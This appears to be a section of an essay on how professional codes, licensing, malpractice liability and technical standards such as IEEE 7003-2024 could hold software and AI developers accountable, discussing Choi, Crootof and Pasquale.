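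The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), a British professional body, revised its code in April 2026. According to ICE (2026), the new version gives members specific guidance on maintaining integrity and accountability when using tools such as AI, explains more clearly how to raise concerns about a member, and puts the environment on a par with health and safety. ICE's guidance is for engineers who use AI to design bridges, whereas the ACM's request for "extraordinary care" with machine learning is for the people who build it. An engineer can remain accountable for a bridge by checking the software's answer with established structural calculations, but the maker of a risk score often has no comparable calculation to check it against. The chair of ICE's ethics committee said the real test would be how members use the code. McNamara and colleagues raised the same question about the ACM's code.

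### The licensing dispute

A licence would give a code more force, since an engineer who lost the licence could no longer do the work. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. At the time, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were working together to define software engineering as a profession, partly by describing the knowledge every practitioner should have.

In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing because it thought licences were premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. The following year the ACM left the joint effort, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. An ACM task force on safety-critical software, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, had also advised against licensing. The critics argued that there was no agreed body of knowledge that engineers could master to assure the public that their software was safe,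 so a licence might give people false confidence. The American licensing system also required a general engineering examination, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers had studied.

The ACM's argument against licences is also a reason not to treat compliance with "generally accepted best practices" as a full defence. If mastering the field's methods could not assure safety in 2000, following them could not by itself show that a developer had taken enough care. The ACM can recommend best practices as a way to reduce risk without contradicting itself. The field has learned a good deal since 2000, but Choi wrote in 2020 that best practices in software still "offer little assurance of rigor or quality".

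Supporters of licensing, such as the computer scientist David Parnas, answered that software engineers should meet requirements like those for other engineers because lives depend on their work. A licence could show that someone knows the basic precautions without guaranteeing perfect software, and CrowdStrike's missing bounds check suggests that such precautions still matter. But CrowdStrike employed experienced people, and a licensing exam cannot make an employer pay for a staged release.

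A licence could also help an engineer refuse an order. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's software engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. An engineer who might lose the right to practise has a stronger reason to report such a scheme, and the employer could not replace that engineer with someone unlicensed.

The American national council that writes engineering licensing examinations offered one in software from 2013 and ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most software jobs did not require a licence, so engineers had little reason to sit the examination.

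Sharma (2025) criticises Choi for stopping short of "proactive professionalization" and argues for licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. The case for licensing is stronger for AI than it was for software in general, because fewer people build AI models than write programs, and a mistake in one model can affect millions of people. But a licensing board would still have to decide what to examine. In 2015 it might well have tested candidates on predicting cost accurately. It would also have to decide how to treat volunteers. Choi cites a survey in which 96% of applications contained open-source components, many written by people who will never apply for a licence.

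### Choi's argument for malpractice

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, would raise standards through malpractice suits. American courts have consistently refused to treat software developers as professionals. In 1992, for example, a federal court in New Jersey rejected a malpractice claim against computer consultants because they were not subject to licensing rules, a higher standard of care or a higher code of ethics. Choi replies that judges first gave doctors their own standard when medicine had little prestige and no settled system of education. On this view, courts could apply malpractice law to software developers before any licensing system exists.

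The argument in *Software as a Profession* runs roughly as follows.

1. Any software of real complexity contains errors, even when competent people write it.
2. These errors come largely from limits in the field's knowledge. Experts disagree about which methods work, and nobody can test every path through a large program.
3. Society depends on software, so a rule that drove developers out of the work would do serious harm.
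4. In an occupation with these three features, jurors can't reliably tell carelessness from bad luck. Courts should then ask whether the defendant departed from the accepted practice of competent peers.
5. Courts should therefore judge software developers by a professional standard of care.

The second premise is close to the ACM's objection to licensing. The ACM thought the field's knowledge was too limited to justify licensing anyone, while Choi thinks this limited knowledge is a reason for courts to defer to the field's practitioners.

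The fourth premise is the most doubtful. American courts have been withdrawing this kind of deference from doctors, whose work still fits all three features. Jurors also decide hard technical questions in other fields with the help of experts. Choi replies that they have not managed to do so for software. After decades of growth, the industry still had almost no case law on reasonable coding, and developers were close to immune from liability.

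Choi does not think the deference should last forever. Courts once treated architects and engineers much like doctors, but became readier to overrule their customs as the science of building improved. In a 1953 California case about a roof with rafters 36 inches apart instead of the customary 24, the court found a load formula more persuasive than an architect's evidence about custom. That departure from custom turned out to be safe, but the same kind of calculation could show that a custom was dangerous. *Gender Shades* similarly gave outsiders a measurement they could compare with the industry's usual practice in face analysis.

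Malpractice law would have some practical advantages for injured people. A firm cannot use a contract waiver to escape a malpractice claim, as software companies often try to do with other claims, and the usual bar on suing for purely financial losses does not ordinarily apply. Rejected tenants, who often cannot recover under ordinary negligence, may still be unable to benefit from this. Courts generally recognise malpractice duties to a professional's clients, and the client of a company that makes screening software is the landlord.

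Under malpractice liability, individual developers would face suits over their own work, and most would need insurance. Choi argues that blame is easier to assign in software than in surgery because records show who wrote each line of code. Those records are less helpful when managers chose the deadline. Choi also suggests an exception for hobbyists and academic researchers.

### AI developers are a harder case

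In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) applied the same three tests to people who train AI models and reached a different conclusion. They do rely on judgement, because no theory predicts which settings will make training work best and they have to choose the labels a model learns from. Even competent work is also expected to cause harm, since a model only approximates the world.

But Choi expects experts to agree more readily about AI models than about ordinary software. A developer can hold back part of the data, test the model on it, and get a score that others can compare. A conventional program may work on a million inputs and crash on the next, so testing a sample of inputs reveals less about it. The advantage is smaller when the held-back data contain the same mistaken label as the training data, as they would have for the health algorithm.

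On the third test, Choi judged that AI services were not yet essential to society, so courts should hold developers strictly liable for now. Developers would then pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American law treated aviation this way in the 1930s, when flying was promising but still dangerous and uncommon. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts move to reasonable care where experts can agree on basic methods, and to the professional standard where they can't.

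Later the same year, Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, put more weight on the professional standard, calling it arguably a better fit while methods are changing fast. Choi still recommended strict liability to those who think AI is unfit for public release. Since then AI has become much more common in offices and hospitals, which weakens the comparison with early aircraft. But people may be able to do without a service even when it is common. A hospital, for example, could still choose patients for extra care without a risk score.

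### Handing the bar back to custom

The professional standard lets the field decide what its members owe the public, which doesn't address Becker's complaint that the field's own standards are too low. This standard may require even less than the ACM's sentence on best practice, because a defendant can win by showing that a respectable minority of practitioners do the same thing.

Rebecca Crootof, reviewing *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell in 2024, gave the example of OpenAI, which had published a list of harms that its models might facilitate and described its attempts to reduce them. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could find those attempts inadequate, whereas under a professional standard the company could win by arguing that it did more than most of its competitors.

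The choice of test would probably also have decided a suit over the health algorithm.

| Legal test | What the court would ask | Likely result for the cost label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Would a prudent developer have compared the scores with illness? | Yes, so the manufacturer was careless |
| Professional standard of care | Did competent developers usually make that comparison? | Apparently not, so the manufacturer was not careless |
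| Strict liability | Did the tool injure this patient? | The manufacturer's care is irrelevant, but the patient must prove the injury |

Choi's first reply is that the alternative has been almost no liability, so even a weak standard would be an improvement. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2020, because judges have since let suits against Character Technologies, Tesla and CrowdStrike go forward under other legal theories.

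Choi also argues that malpractice suits would improve customary practice. Experts would have to testify about what competent developers do, and where no norm existed, the profession would face pressure to create one. Courts could punish practices that nearly everyone condemns, and Choi wants the field to compile a list of its worst practices. Such a list would help with failures like CrowdStrike's, but it would not have included the cost label, because hardly anyone in the industry condemned it before 2019.

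Choi concedes that the 737 MAX case could go either way. Jurors free to apply their own sense of reasonableness might well blame Boeing for relying on a single sensor. Under the professional standard, they would instead ask whether the developers had followed DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, and the unwritten norms of their specialty. Experts might consider the design routine or think Boeing's rushed process fell short.

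As a compromise, Crootof suggests applying different standards to different decisions. Courts already do this in health care, where they may apply ordinary reasonable care when a pharmacist fills a prescription with the wrong drug. For AI, a court could defer to experts on how many layers a model should have, but decide for itself whether the developer should have checked the results for each group of patients. This would keep most of the appeal of Choi's proposal. However, judges would have to decide which standard applies to which decisions, and Crootof warns that an early ruling could be hard to undo.

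### Pasquale's proposal for duties about data

In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019), Frank Pasquale proposes that regulators write standards for how firms collect, analyse and use data, and that judges draw on those standards when deciding how much care a firm owed. A firm that relied on faulty data would have to compensate the people it harmed, and could face punitive damages if it relied on such data repeatedly or wilfully.

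Pasquale distinguishes inaccurate data from inappropriate data. A program that detects skin cancer can outperform dermatologists on average but do badly on dark skin if its training photographs show mostly light skin. A subtler example is a model that learns that poorer patients do worse after an organ transplant and recommends against giving them one. As with the cost label, the records may be correct but inappropriate for the decision. A good doctor would ask why these patients do worse. If they have trouble getting to follow-up appointments, the answer is to help with transport.

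This proposal avoids the main weakness of Choi's, because an industry could not protect itself by collectively adopting a bad practice. But it works only if the regulator notices the fault. American regulators wrote rules on clinical algorithms five years after the study of the cost tool, and even then tied the main duties to a tool's inputs. Choi complains that regulators' software standards have been so general that almost any practice satisfies them. Vague orders can also fail in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not enforce an order requiring a "reasonably designed" data security programme.

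The two proposals could work together. A regulator could set a few specific duties, such as testing a medical tool against patients' health, and leave other choices to professional judgement. Pasquale wants lawsuits to continue alongside regulation, partly because a serious failure in court can prompt a regulator to act.

### A detailed standard: IEEE 7003-2024

A technical standard can be more specific than a code of ethics, and a regulator or court can adopt it. A team that follows IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, keeps a "bias profile", a record of how it considered bias throughout the system's life. The team identifies the people the system may affect, examines whether the data represent them, and assesses the risks. It uses stated criteria to choose data for checking the system, describes the uses for which it has validated the system, and watches for changes after release.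 The standard mainly covers process and does not set one acceptable level of bias for every system.

As with NIST's framework, the manufacturer of the cost tool could have done most of this without finding the fault. The bias profile might have exposed it, but only if someone who knew about unequal access to care had read the team's reasons for predicting cost.

A more reliable rule would require developers to test every model against at least one measure of its real purpose besides the training label. This won't always be practical. An employer knows how well its hires performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and Amsterdam had no independent record of which welfare applications deserved investigation. In such cases developers would have to collect new data or admit that they could not verify the label.

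Volunteers write IEEE standards in working groups that are largely open to anyone, and a wider group then votes on the draft. But companies can spare people for this work more easily than charities can, as with the EU's standards. The pool of experts is also small. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists worldwide. A small group can reach agreement faster, but its members are more likely to share an employer or a blind spot. Choi also notes that many of the field's leaders have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic, and asks whether an occupation should govern itself when its leaders doubt that it can.

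Codes and standards are also slow to change. The IEEE started work on the bias standard in 2017 and published it in early 2025. In those years language models went from a research topic to a tool for screening job applicants. IEEE standards can stay in force for about ten years before the institute must revise them or let them lapse, and the ACM took 26 years to replace its 1992 Code. Professional custom can change faster, but under Choi's proposal a court would examine it only after someone had been hurt.

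A standard would stay useful longer if it separated lasting duties from current methods. The duty to test a model against its real purpose should still make sense in ten years. The paired-résumé test that researchers recommended in 2024 was out of date by mid-2025, so a committee would do better to list such tests in an annex it can revise every few months.
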